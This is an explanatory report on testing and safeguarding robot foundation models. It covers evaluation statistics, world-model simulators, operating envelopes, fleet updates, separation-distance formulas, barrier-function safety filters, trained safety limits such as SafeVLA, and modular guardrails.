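In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues at Toyota Research Institute tested whether pretraining a robot foundation model on many tasks makes a robot better at each one. They pretrained models on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, then compared them, with and without fine-tuning on a given task, to policies trained from scratch on that task alone.

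The team carried out about 1,800 runs on real two-armed robots and more than 47,000 in simulation. They ran each policy 50 times on real robots or about 200 times in simulation for each task and set of conditions. The tasks on real robots ranged from moving a kiwi to the centre of a table to coring and slicing an apple.

The person supervising a real run did not know which policy was controlling the robot. The team ran every policy from one starting arrangement, in random order, before moving on to the next, so a change in the afternoon light would affect all the policies about equally. The operator restored the objects to their places by matching the live camera picture to an overlay of the intended scene.

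For each run, the operator answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the robot had dropped the apple. Different people later rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 real runs and disagreed with the recorded success result in 2.3% of those. An error of this size matters little when policies succeed about half the time, which was the difficulty the team aimed for, but it would make a claimed failure rate below 1% meaningless.

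To compare two policies, the team used a sequential test. It checks paired results one at a time and stops when the difference is clear, while keeping the chance of wrongly declaring a difference below 5%. When comparing several policies, they required stronger evidence for each pair so that the 5% limit applied to the whole group. They did not extend this correction across tasks, so a few of the differences on individual tasks may be flukes.

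Averaged across tasks, the fine-tuned models beat the policies trained from scratch, and they could match them with a third to a fifth of the task-specific data. For setting a breakfast table, a fine-tuned model given 15% of the demonstrations beat a policy trained from scratch on all of them. Without fine-tuning, the pretrained model did not consistently beat single-task policies. This matters for instructed robots because the clearest gains came from training for the specific job. Barreiros and colleagues suspect that the pretrained model's small language component made it hard to steer with words, and they report promising early results from larger models.

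The test conditions also affected how the two methods compared. Of 16 simulated tasks that had been part of its pretraining, the fine-tuned model was clearly better in 3 under familiar conditions and in 10 with new lighting, camera positions, colours and textures. A company that tested only under familiar conditions could have concluded that the two methods were about equally good.

The average results did not reveal a serious failure on one task. When the robot had to turn a cup upside down, the fine-tuned model succeeded in only 33.5% of runs, far less often than either alternative. In 89 of 200 runs, the robot never left its starting position. This behaviour disappeared when the team changed the lighting and textures, which should have made the task harder. Under the new conditions, the task where the fine-tuned model did worse than single-task training was stacking plates. Testing under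 only one set of conditions would have missed one of the two problems.

Barreiros and colleagues warn that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise. Even with 50 runs, the uncertainty around a success rate generally spans 20 to 30 percentage points. The accompanying data set, *Data from* (2026), lists the outcomes of individual runs, so others can redo the analysis. This is better than usual practice. According to the survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), for example, RoboArena, in which seven institutions compare policies in thousands of real runs, does not report uncertainty ranges or how often it tested each policy.

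Better statistics can reduce the number of test runs needed. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) presents a sequential test that uses scores more detailed than pass or fail. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a case in which testers needed 80 pass-or-fail trials to establish a difference but only 18 with a continuous score. These savings apply to comparing two policies and do not reduce the time it takes to observe a rare accident. Recording near misses, as Chen and colleagues did, helps with rare accidents because it also gives more detail than whether an accident happened.

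The Toyota study is useful for oversight because it shows how much effort testing takes. It used 1,800 careful runs to compare a few policies on eight real tasks. The study did not test safety, and its tasks took place on tabletops.

### Simulators and learned world models

A simulator can run thousands of trials overnight without breaking anything. A conventional simulator calculates movement and contact from physical rules and three-dimensional models that people build. A robot can perform better or worse in simulation than in reality. In the Toyota study, all the policies did better with a real kiwi and a real mug than with simulated ones. The mug result seems to come from a time limit that cut off slow attempts in the simulator, but the team had not yet explained the kiwi result.

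A learned world model requires less manual construction. It is a neural network that predicts what the robot's cameras will show after each action. The policy receives these predicted images in place of real ones and chooses its next action, and the world model predicts again. According to *GigaWorld-1* (2026), a world model useful for evaluation must correctly predict which policies are better, how often each succeeds, and what risks each carries.

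World models are already good at ranking policies. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a test of six policies, with 90 sessions for each, in which the world model's predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.983 with the real ones (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). The test was easier than it may seem, because the world model received each policy's sequence of actions and had to predict only the results. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 between predicted and real success. It also found that the predicted kinds of failure broadly matched those on the real robot, which is closer to what a safety engineer needs to know than a success rate.

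A world model's success rates can correlate highly with a real robot's and still all be too high or too low. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) compared two world models with a real robot, and both overestimated its success rates. One cause may be that a world model shows the robot completing a task when its actions would have failed. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports that earlier models often showed success after a failed grasp. Its own model reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

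Other world models underestimate how well policies perform. In *PrimeSim* (2026), a comparison model underrated the three best of eight policies by 12 to 18 points, while PrimeSim itself was off by 2.8 points on average. *PrimeSim* and *DreamTrue* both measured error against a conventional simulator, so their figures exclude any error in that simulator. Using fewer refinement steps per prediction saves computing time but can change how policies rank. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) found that with only two steps, some world models reversed the order that two policies had on the real robot.

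An average error of 2.8 points is small enough for choosing between two versions of a policy that succeed 60% and 80% of the time, but far too large to support a claim that a policy fails less than 1% of the time. Running more simulated trials would not help, because the error comes from the world model rather than from having too few trials. Even a million simulated hours without a failure would set a tight bound only on the failure rate in simulation.

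Simulation is more convincing for finding faults than for proving there are none. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes tests of Google's robot policies inside a version of its video generator Veo. The team searched for scenes in which a policy would do something unsafe, then recreated some of them with real robots and saw the same behaviour. Once a fault appears on a real robot, the simulator's accuracy no longer matters. But when the objects were new, all the policies did badly and were harder to tell apart.

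### What a mathematical proof can cover

Formal verification would avoid the problem of sampling. It is a mathematical proof that a system meets a written requirement in every situation the proof describes, including ones nobody has tried.

For a controller, the requirement can be as simple as stopping within a set distance. Suppose an arm moves at up to 1 metre per second, reacts to a stop signal within 0.1 seconds and then slows down at 5 metres per second squared. It travels up to 0.1 metres before it starts to brake and up to another 0.1 metres while braking. An engineer can therefore prove that the arm stops within 0.2 metres of where it was when the signal arrived, whatever task it was doing. The proof depends on the stated assumptions, so it would no longer hold if a heavier load weakened the braking.

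It also assumes that a stop signal arrives. If the signal comes from a gate switch, engineers can examine the switch and its wiring. If it comes from a large network that has to recognise a child's hand in a camera picture, the proof needs a requirement such as "whenever a child's hand is within 0.5 metres, the network sends a signal". Nobody knows how to define "a child's hand" in pixel values so that the definition covers hands that are gloved, in shadow or half hidden behind a cushion. The size of the networks is also an obstacle, but engineers would still lack this definition even with unlimited computing power.

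Researchers can sometimes prove the narrower claim that a network's output stays the same when the pixels of a particular picture change slightly. This protects against camera noise in that picture, but it does not cover a picture in which the child stands somewhere else, or show that the original output was right. For robots, these guarantees would have to hold over a sequence of movements, each of which changes the next picture. Li and colleagues list this as an open problem in the field.

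### Testing a smaller promise

A company can reduce the number of requests it has to test by limiting what it promises the robot can do. An operating envelope states the places, objects, people and tasks for which the company has judged the robot fit. For the warehouse robot that moves items from a shelf to a conveyor, one action, 40 kinds of package, six shelf heights and nobody inside the fence give 240 combinations instead of 24,000. At five minutes per trial, one tester could try each combination 30 times in 600 hours. If every trial succeeded, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 10% for each combination and 0.04% for the mix as a whole. GXO's plan to assess each use of the humanoid Apollo separately would also limit what the robot is promised to do.

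Ando, of Panasonic's research centre in Singapore, argues in *Deployment intelligence for physical AI* that the envelope should include the site's working routines, its computer connections and the limits of what the model can recognise, as well as the physical surroundings. A hospital delivery robot may be in a corridor on its map but still outside its envelope because the lifts are overloaded or the staff have changed their routine. An arm may also be outside its envelope when it can grip an object but its model cannot distinguish that object from a forbidden one.

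Ando also proposes that developers publish a deployment-evidence card with their results. The card lists which robot they tested, where and for how long, how often people intervened, how much setup it took, what happens when the robot gets into difficulty, and what nobody measured. The following card for the warehouse robot uses invented numbers.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Robot and site | One fixed arm behind a fence, warehouse A |
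| Permitted task | Move boxes, bottles and soft bags from shelf to conveyor |
| Excluded | Open containers, glass, anything over 8 kilograms |
| Test | 600 trials over 12 days with one model version |
| Result | 4 failures, all dropped bags; 9 interventions |
| Setup | 3 days, including 40 demonstrations |
| Fallback | Stop and call a worker |
| Not measured | Other warehouses, night lighting, effect of model updates |

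A buyer can calculate from this card that the failure rate is probably below about 1.5% in warehouse A. The last row keeps the buyer from assuming that the figure also holds in warehouse B. Ando considers the card easy to adopt because a developer can fill it in without running new experiments.

Ando also rejects combining everything into one average score, because a high success rate could then make up for missing safety evidence. Safety, security, governance, updates and the envelope would each have to meet its own threshold. But he leaves each industry to set the thresholds, and without them a card can inform a decision but isn't enough to settle it. The proposal is conceptual and contains no new data, and Ando acknowledges that nobody has shown on a large scale that such evidence predicts later failures. He suggests testing this by collecting the evidence at the start of a pilot, then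 checking whether the robots that looked better prepared needed fewer interventions.

The robot also has to stay within its envelope in practice. A worker may put glass on the shelf, and the robot's model may be confident that it can handle glass. Ando cites such overconfidence as one reason it is hard to detect when a model has left its area of competence. The fence and the weight limit are easier to enforce than the rule against open containers.

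Releasing a robot in stages adds evidence from ordinary use to the evidence from trials. Ando's phases begin with setup and realistic tests, followed by a pilot at one site and then a transfer to another, with further tests for updates and for conditions such as a lost network connection or a low battery. The transfer matters because a pilot may succeed only thanks to an engineer who knows the building and restarts the robot whenever it gets stuck.

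The 3/n rule can help a company decide how quickly to expand. Suppose ten robots work for 1,000 hours each without serious harm. The upper bound is then three serious harms per 10,000 hours. If the company next runs 100 robots for 1,000 hours each, up to 30 serious harms would still be compatible with the first stage's results, though the true number may well be zero. The company can expand in smaller steps, or keep a person beside each robot until the record is longer.

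### One update for the whole fleet

A programming mistake in one conventional robot cell does not stop the others, because they run different programs. Robots that share a model also share its faults, so a warehouse cannot rely on a second robot to take over from the first if both have received the same faulty update.

Suppose an update causes a fault in one of every 10,000 tasks, and each robot does 20 tasks an hour. One robot would work for 500 hours on average before the fault appeared, while in a fleet of 1,000 robots it would appear about twice an hour. If the company first sent the update to ten robots, the fault would appear about once every 50 hours, and the company could stop the rollout before the rest of the fleet received it. Updating the whole fleet at once would reveal the fault sooner but cause many more failures.

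A small change to training may have a large effect on behaviour. In the Toyota study, some demonstrations began with a few moments in which the robot hardly moved. Removing these moments improved the single-task policies in simulation, but after the same clean-up the pretrained model more often started on a task that nobody had requested. After finishing its tests, the team discovered that a coding error had wrongly scaled some of the training data. Repeating the real runs would have cost too much, so the team compared the faulty and corrected models on a smaller set of simulated tasks. The difference was small under familiar conditions, but the corrected model did better under changed ones.

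Barreiros and colleagues point out that their statistics apply to the particular trained networks they tested. Retraining on the same data would produce a different network because of chance differences during training. The uncertainty ranges do not cover that variation, so strictly speaking, every retrained model starts with no test record.

Retesting after an update means running the old and new versions from the same starting arrangements, without telling the evaluators which is which. The results need to be broken down by task, because the average can improve even if the robot can no longer turn over a cup. The tests should also include dangerous requests that the old version refused and faults that earlier updates were meant to fix. Ando would require such tests for a new prompt, map, skill library or safety monitor as well as for a new model. By the same logic, changing the quality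 setting in π0.7's prompt would call for a retest, even though the model's weights stay the same. The company also needs to check that it can return to the old version if the new one does badly.

Such tests take a lot of time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 95% to 90% success on one task, a company needs about 430 runs with each version. For 20 tasks, that comes to roughly 17,000 runs, or 290 hours at one minute per run. Sequential tests reduce the number of runs somewhat, and *Physical AI* cites one that saved up to 32% of trials. Testing many tasks also produces false alarms. If each of 20 tasks has a 5% chance of showing a difference by luck, the chance that at least one does so is 64%. The company should therefore repeat the test on the suspicious task before it rejects the update or dismisses the result as noise.

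Frequent updates also make it harder to support a claim of less than one serious harm per million hours. If a company with 1,000 robots updates them every month, each version accumulates about 333,000 hours. A month without serious harm supports an upper bound of only nine per million hours. The company would need 9,000 robots to collect the 3 million hours needed to support the claim within a month.

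The company could argue that the old hours still count because the new model is nearly the same as the old one. This is reasonable up to a point, especially with regression tests, but the formula does not determine how many of the old hours should count, which is a matter of judgement. The company could update less often, but known faults would then remain for longer. It could also base its strictest safety claims on parts of the robot that a model update does not change, such as a separate limit on speed and force.

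## Which limits hold whatever the model decides?

A mechanical stop that keeps a robot arm from turning past a certain angle works the same after a model update, and regardless of what instructions a worker types. Engineers can test it once and keep relying on the result, which they can't do with the model. But such limits cover only what a simple device can measure, mainly position, distance, speed and force.

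### Safety functions outside the policy

A safety function is a part of a machine that keeps a hazard within a limit. A protective stop halts the robot when a person opens a gate or steps in front of a scanner. Speed and force limits cap how fast the robot moves and how hard it pushes. A restricted zone is a region the robot may not enter. Mechanical stops are the crudest way to enforce one, but they are very dependable. *Vision and RTLS Safety Implementation in an Experimental Human—Robot Collaboration Scenario* explains that stops on the robot itself can restrict an axis, so that a fault does not carry the arm into its surroundings.

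Engineers can also add a simple trusted controller that takes over from the policy. The policy drives the robot until just before the trusted controller would be unable to bring it to a safe state. If an arm needs 0.2 metres to stop, the controller must take over at least 0.2 metres before the edge of a forbidden zone. Engineers then have to verify the trusted controller and the switch to it, but not the policy.

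In each case the policy only proposes movements. Ando (2026), in *A Roadmap for Physical AI Foundation Models in Robotics*, argues that authority over safety should stay separate from the model, because a single large model can't handle a robot's constraints on delay, energy, heat and safety. Delay alone is a strong reason, since an arm moving at 1 metre per second would reach a hand 30 centimetres away before a half-second check finished. Li and colleagues add that a physical injury can't be undone the way a harmful post can be deleted from a website.

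Published research code often lacks basic checks. *How VLAs Fail Differently* (Gupta, 2026) reports that the deployment script for OpenVLA, a widely used open model, sends the model's raw outputs to the motors without checking them against any bounds, and that π0's code does no validation either. Industrial arms usually have limits in their own controllers, which apply even when the model's code has no checks, but a home-built robot may have no limits outside the model's code.

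Simple limits seem to reduce a robot's success rate only slightly. In simulation, Gupta capped the positions and speeds that three learned policies could command. Their success rates fell by one, two and six percentage points, and none of these drops was statistically significant. But the number of speed violations was a poor predictor of whether a run would fail. One policy failed in 38% of its runs, mostly by making wrong movements that looked physically normal.

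### How far away must a person be?

The Association for Advancing Automation's *ISO/TS 15066 Explained* lists four ways for a robot and a person to share a space. The robot can stand still while the person is there, the person can guide the arm by hand, the robot can move with limited power and force, or it can keep its distance, which is called speed and separation monitoring. In *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, Marvel and Norcross describe how external observer systems built into the cell do this, so the monitoring does not depend on the program or policy that moves the arm.

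The protective separation distance is the shortest distance at which the robot can still stop before it touches the person. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, give the formula from the technical specification ISO/TS 15066:

S = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

Sh is how far the person moves while the robot reacts and stops. Sr is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake, and Ss is how far it moves while braking. C is how far a body part can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. Zd and Zr allow for errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot.

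Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, the speed the standards assume. The robot moves towards the person at 1 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and needs another 0.3 seconds to stop. The person covers 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 metres in that time. The robot covers 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 metres before it brakes and, if it slows evenly, 0.5 × 1 × 0.3 = 0.15 metres while braking. Together they close 0.89 metres, before any margins are added.

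DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), guidance from the German accident insurers, includes a table of typical margins for cameras and laser scanners that monitor a volume of space. A sensor that can detect an object 55 millimetres wide will detect an upper arm, so at most a forearm and hand can already be inside, and the margin is 388 millimetres. A sensor that needs an object 70 millimetres wide may miss the whole arm, so the margin rises to 850 millimetres. DGUV adds 50 millimetres for the person's position, plus the width of the smallest detectable object, because a body part may have to be fully inside the monitored volume before the sensor registers it. The table leaves out the robot's position error.

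| Part of the distance | Sensor detects 55 mm | Sensor detects 70 mm |
|---|---|---|
| Person's movement | 640 mm | 640 mm |
| Robot's movement before braking | 100 mm | 100 mm |
| Robot's movement while braking | 150 mm | 150 mm |
| Reach past the sensor's boundary | 388 mm | 850 mm |
| Smallest detectable object | 55 mm | 70 mm |
| Uncertainty about the person's position | 50 mm | 50 mm |
| Total | 1,383 mm | 1,860 mm |

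The slightly coarser sensor adds almost half a metre, nearly twice the distance that the robot itself travels. (DGUV's own examples come to 973 and 1,450 millimetres. They assume 0.3 seconds in total and start from the edge of everything the robot can reach, so they don't add its movement.)

The specification allows the distance to change with the robot's speed. If the robot slows to 0.25 metres per second and brakes just as hard, it stops in 0.075 seconds. The total of the first three rows then falls from 890 to about 314 millimetres, mostly because the person has less time to walk before the robot stops. A robot can therefore slow down as someone comes closer and stop only if they keep coming.

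The formula doesn't depend on the task or the instruction, so it is useful for a robot whose tasks nobody listed. The object in the gripper still matters a little, because a long knife brings the hazard closer to the person and a heavy pot lengthens the braking distance. The engineer therefore has to calculate with the longest and heaviest object the robot may carry, and enforce those limits on length and weight too.

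In a home kitchen, requiring a separation of 1.4 metres would keep the robot still most of the time that anyone was in the room. The robot has to rely on limited force instead, or on a mixture of separation and limited force. Himmelsbach and colleagues describe earlier work in which the robot keeps moving close to a person and stops completely only on contact.

Another way to shorten the distance is to recognise what is approaching. Existing sensors treat a delivery cart like a person, and Himmelsbach and colleagues propose using thermal cameras to tell them apart, so that the robot need not slow down as much for a cart. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* describes a system that uses neural networks to locate people and then lets the robot move at the highest speed allowed. Both proposals save time, but a recognition error can shorten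 the distance to a person. For example, clothing weakens the heat signal a thermal camera picks up, so someone in a thick coat and helmet could look more like a cart.

### A filter that changes the command

A protective stop interrupts the task even when a small correction would be enough. A safety filter, a component outside the policy, alters or blocks actions that would break a stated limit. Safety filters are commonly built with a control barrier function, which *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes as a computationally fast and minimally invasive way to enforce safety.

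Let *d* be the distance between the robot and a person, and *m* the minimum distance allowed. The filter limits the speed *v* at which the robot approaches:

v ≤ α(d − m)

The constant α determines how early the robot has to slow down. With α = 1 per second, *d* = 1.5 metres and *m* = 0.5 metres, the robot may approach at up to 1 metre per second. At a distance of 1 metre the limit is 0.5 metres per second, at 0.6 metres it is 0.1, and at 0.5 metres it is zero.

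Even a robot that always approaches as fast as the filter permits never gets closer than the minimum. The remaining gap is *h* = *d* − *m*. If the person stands still, the gap shrinks at the rate α*h*, so after *t* seconds it is h(0)e^(−αt), which never reaches zero. With α at 1 per second, a gap of 1 metre shrinks to 37 centimetres after one second, 14 after two and 5 after three.

In general, *x* is the state of the robot and its surroundings, *u* is the command, and *h*(*x*) is any smooth function that is zero or positive when the state is safe. The filter requires

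ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

where ḣ is the rate at which *h* changes and α is now an increasing function with α(0) = 0. At the edge of the safe region *h* is zero, so the condition becomes ḣ ≥ 0 and *h* cannot fall any further. A system that starts in the safe region therefore stays there. In the example, ḣ is the approach speed with a minus sign, which gives back the speed limit above.

Many commands meet the condition, and the filter chooses the one closest to what the policy wanted:

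minimise ‖u − u_VLA‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

If the VLA commands 1.4 metres per second towards a person 1.5 metres away and 0.3 metres per second sideways, the filter reduces the speed towards the person to 1.0 metres per second and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. If the VLA had commanded 0.8 metres per second towards the person, the filter would have changed nothing.

### What the guarantee assumes

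The proof holds only if the measured distances are correct. If the camera overestimates every distance by 0.2 metres, the robot will come to rest 0.3 metres from the person instead of 0.5. An engineer who knows the largest possible error can add it to *m*, but that doesn't help when the camera misses the person altogether.

The proof also depends on a correct model of how everything moves. The calculation above assumed the person was standing still. If the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second from 1.5 metres away, the condition allows the gap to shrink by at most 1 metre per second, so the robot has to back away at at least 0.6 metres per second. If a wall behind the robot prevents this, no command satisfies the condition, so the optimisation has no solution.

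Braking limits how large α can be. A robot that follows the speed limit exactly has to slow down at a rate of α*v*. The robot in the separation example stops from 1 metre per second in 0.3 seconds, so it can brake at about 3.3 metres per second squared. At that speed, α = 1 per second requires only 1 metre per second squared, but α = 5 per second requires 5, and the robot would overshoot. A reaction time of 0.1 seconds requires a further margin.

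*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies a filter of this kind, called AEGIS, to the output of π0.5. A vision-language model uses the instruction and a picture of the scene to name the one object most likely to be in the way, such as a red milk carton. A second model finds that object in the picture, and depth cameras measure where its surface is. The software fits one ellipsoid around the object and another around the robot's gripper, and *h* is the distance between them. Calculating the corrected command takes about a third of a millisecond, under 2% of each control cycle, and the VLA needs no retraining.

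The team tested AEGIS in 1,600 simulated runs of 16 tabletop tasks, with obstacles placed near the target or in the robot's path. When the robot could both move and rotate its gripper, π0.5 avoided collisions in 17.1% of runs alone and 68.9% with the filter. Task success also rose, from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because the unfiltered robot kept knocking over things in front of the object it was meant to pick up. With the gripper's rotation locked, the filter raised the share of collision-free runs from 18.7% to 77.9%.

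Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will not hit the obstacle, assuming that the software identifies the right obstacle and that the ellipsoid encloses all of it. Between a fifth and a third of the filtered runs still had a collision, and Hu and colleagues trace most of the collisions to cases where one of these assumptions was false. Sometimes the vision-language model named the wrong object. The software also discards the 20% of measured points farthest from the object's centre to remove noise, which can make the ellipsoid too small. The filter protects only the gripper, so the robot's elbow can still hit something.

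The correction can also disrupt the policy. To avoid an obstacle, AEGIS may lift the arm higher than it ever went in the training data, and the VLA may then behave erratically and fail to return to the task. This may be why success on the longest tasks fell from 54.3% to 46.3% with full movement, although it rose from 35.8% to 43.8% with rotation locked. The team also ran the filter on a real arm in two tasks, but it reports those results only as videos, without success rates.

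### Limits learned in training

Developers can instead train the policy to avoid harm in the first place. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, did this with reinforcement learning, in which the robot tries things in simulation and the training adjusts the policy according to the results. Every safety violation has a cost, such as hitting a door, knocking a knife off the edge of a table or touching a hot stove. The policy must maximise its expected reward for completing tasks under the constraint

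E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ b

Here *c* is the cost of taking action *a* in state *s* at step *t*, γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later costs less weight, and *b* is the limit. E is the average over all the runs the policy might produce. During training, a multiplier sets how heavily costs are penalized. It rises while the average cost is above *b* and falls while it is below.

The constraint limits the average number of violations per run, so a single run can still exceed it. If *b* is 2, a policy that causes no violations in 98 runs out of 100 and a hundred in each of the other two meets the constraint exactly. Zhang and colleagues set the limit above zero, at 20% of the average that FLaRe, a comparison method that trains only for task success, had settled at.

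The results are nonetheless good. The costs in the table are average violation counts per run.

| Simulated task | Cost, FLaRe | Cost, SafeVLA | Success, FLaRe | Success, SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 12.4 | 1.9 | 82.2% | 86.5% |
| Pick up an object | 7.1 | 0.4 | 91.2% | 92.8% |
| Find and pick up an object | 43.4 | 8.1 | 60.5% | 63.7% |

SafeVLA's total safety cost across the three tasks was 83.6% lower, and the robot did not become worse at its tasks. SafeVLA also remained fairly safe when it failed. When Zhang and colleagues gave the policies unfamiliar goals and instructions, almost every run failed, but the average safety cost was 71.7 for FLaRe and 2.2 for SafeVLA.

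But the learned limit weakens when the surroundings change. For finding an object, 20% of FLaRe's settled cost is about 2.3. SafeVLA's cost was below that under familiar conditions, but between 2.5 and 3.2 in all four tests with changed colours, lighting or materials. Those costs are still far below FLaRe's, but a designer could not have relied on 2.3 as a limit in any of the four tests. The cost also depends on the hazards in the training scenes, and it rose to 5.0 when the team trained in simple one-room scenes without the deliberately risky arrangements.

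A violation count is also a poor measure of severity. A robot that pushes against a door for ten steps adds ten to the count, while one that knocks a knife off a table adds one, because Zhang and colleagues count events of that kind only once.

Later methods try to improve on limiting the average safety cost. *ShieldVLA* (2026) trains a second network to estimate, from camera images, whether the robot can still avoid an unsafe state. Training rewards progress on the task when the robot can, and recovery when it is close to losing that ability. The reported safety cost is 57% lower than SafeVLA's on average, and the success rate is 13 percentage points higher. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses a video world model to predict the safety costs of the robot's actions during training. Both methods still leave the limit inside trained networks, so an engineer can't check it separately.

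The SafeVLA and AEGIS results are not directly comparable because they come from different robots, tasks and measures. Developers can use both methods together. A policy that rarely heads for an obstacle gives the filter less to correct, and SafeVLA's training covers hazards for which AEGIS has no *h*, such as a hot stove.

### Separate guardrails or one well-trained model

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* that training can't replace separate safety modules. They propose two gates between the model and the motors. A decision gate examines the plan and can reject it or ask the user what they meant. An action gate corrects the movements, as AEGIS does. The gates should share no parameters or training objectives with the model they guard, and no command should be able to bypass them.

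The main argument for a separate safety module is that training can make the model's mistakes rarer, but if safety exists only inside the model, nothing else can stop a mistake from causing harm. Catastrophes are also rare in training data, so the model has few examples of the worst cases to learn from. And an engineer can test or replace a separate module without retraining everything else.

The opposing view is that safety should be trained into the model. Training has made chatbots noticeably better behaved, and SafeVLA shows a similar effect in simulated robots. Supporters can also point to AEGIS, whose outside corrections on long tasks pushed the policy into situations it could not handle. A model that had learned to avoid obstacles would have planned its whole movement around them.

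Kim and colleagues describe a case in which separate modules work together badly. A household robot is carrying a hot pan to the counter when a child walks towards its path. A decision gate with a fixed rule against hot objects near children rejects the plan, and the robot freezes in the middle of the room, still holding the pan. They suggest turning the rule into a constraint that the action gate can enforce, such as staying 1 metre from the child instead of the 0.3 metres that would be enough for ordinary collision avoidance. The robot then slows down, goes around the child and puts the pan somewhere farther away.

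This is a good solution in principle, but the article is a position paper and reports no experiments. The solution also depends on a model recognising that the pan is hot and that the small person is a child. If the model misses either one, it will pass on the wrong distance.

The weakest point in the argument is the assumption that the gates are independent, as Kim and colleagues partly acknowledge. A decision gate that understands plans is a large model, and large models from different companies often learn from the same data. Suppose a robot's model proposes something harmful once in 1,000 tasks and the gate misses 1% of harmful plans. If their errors are independent, a harmful plan gets through once in 100,000 tasks. If the gate instead misses half of the robot model's harmful plans, because both models misread the same kinds of picture, one gets through every 2,000 tasks.

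A robot run by a single VLA has no written plan for the decision gate to check, so Kim and colleagues would skip that gate and rely mainly on the action gate. Unless the developer adds a planning level that writes out subtasks, their architecture therefore gives these robots the least protection against misjudged tasks, although they need it most.

The case for separate modules is strong for limits on distance, speed and force, because those modules can be simple and use their own sensors. It is weaker for limits that depend on what a task means, because the separate module then has to be another model. A second model can also be wrong, though it may still be worth having.

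### When cutting the power makes the robot fall

The safest response to almost any fault in a fixed arm is to cut the power, because brakes then lock the joints and hold the arm in place. But a two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance, so it collapses without power.

A fall can be worse than the movement that the stop was meant to prevent. If a robot 1.7 metres tall toppled without bending, its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres per second, even if its walking speed were limited to 1 metre per second. This estimate treats the robot as a uniform rod. A robot whose knees gave way would fall more slowly and land closer to its feet.

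The alternative is a controlled stop, in which the robot stops walking, crouches or sits down and only then switches off. This needs working motors, a charged battery, accurate balance sensors and a controller that can keep the robot upright on the way down. A person may be pressing the emergency button because one of these has failed. Engineers like cutting the power because it is simple and works even when the computer has crashed, but a legged robot has to give up some of that simplicity.

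Sitting down also needs more room. If it takes 2 seconds, a person moving at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.6 × (0.1 + 2) = 3.36 metres before the robot has finished, compared with 0.64 metres in the earlier calculation. The engineer would also have to add the area the robot could hit if it still fell over.

Barrier functions are hard to write for walking. For a robot standing still, *h* could be the distance from the point below its centre of mass to the edge of its feet. But people and most agile humanoids deliberately tip past that edge with every quick step and catch themselves with the next foot. A filter that kept *h* positive would prevent this. A better *h* would have to predict where the next foot can land and whether the floor there is slippery.

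Learned controllers may be better than hand-written ones at recovering from a push or a slip, since their training can include millions of simulated falls. This weakens the case for a simple trusted controller, because the controller that takes over may no longer be simple. In Figure's Helix 02, for example, a learned network already handles balance. If the robot needs that network to sit down safely, part of the safety function is again inside the learned system, and the evidence that it works has to come from fall tests rather than a short proof.

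The right kind of stop also depends on what is holding the robot up. Cutting the power would have been a good response to the Unitree H1 that thrashed while hanging from a stand, but it would be a bad one on a staircase, where the robot could fall on someone below. Until a controlled stop has a long test record, a site can keep people farther away than the robot is tall, or use a wheeled base that stays upright without power. The wheeled base is easier to use in a home, where it is hard to keep that much space clear.

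### Cleaning products in the same bowl

Suppose someone asks a robot to get a toilet bowl really clean. The robot pours in bleach and then an acidic limescale remover, and the mixture gives off chlorine gas.

The arm moves slowly, pushes against nothing, stays well away from people and enters no restricted zone. The value of a distance-based barrier function, *h*, stays positive throughout, so a filter would pass every command unchanged. Gupta makes the same point about monitors that check only actions, arguing that whether an action is correct also depends on the scene and the instruction.

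Defining *h* by the amount of chlorine in the air would act too late, because the bottle is already empty by the time a sensor measures any. Turning the chemical rule into a physical one is more useful. The owner could keep cleaning products in a cupboard whose lock releases one bottle at a time, or the robot could carry a single cleaner that is safe with everything else in the house. Researchers have also begun to connect semantic rules to filters. *Your Model Already Knows* mentions work by Brunke and colleagues that uses barrier functions to enforce such rules without changing the policy. All of these methods work only for hazards that somebody has thought of.

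Training could cover the mixing of cleaners if the developers included it. SafeVLA already has a category for dangerous equipment, where a penalty for mixing cleaners would fit. But the models that Chen and colleagues trained to refuse still failed on tasks that looked nearly alike, and they might fail here too because bottles of cleaner look so similar.

A decision gate has the best chance here, because many language models can identify the danger of mixing bleach and acid. The robot can also hold the bottle upright for several seconds while a slow model checks the plan. It couldn't wait that long if a hand were in the arm's way. But the earlier tests of instruction checkers give little reason to expect the gate to catch every case, and this request contains no harmful words.

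The gate would also need information about what is already in the bowl. π0.7 receives images that go back about six seconds, so they would not show bleach that the robot poured a minute earlier. A written log of subtasks could provide this information if the gate reads it. Neither the log nor the lock on the cupboard would help if a person had poured in the bleach before the robot arrived.

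## Can people and monitors detect a failure in time to stop it?

A safety filter enforces a limit that an engineer set in advance, but many failures break no such limit. For example, a robot may close its gripper beside a mug, move the empty gripper to the shelf and make the movements of putting the mug down. A runtime monitor is a component that tracks the robot as it works and raises an alarm when failure looks likely. The robot can then stop, try again or call a person.

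### What a monitor can measure

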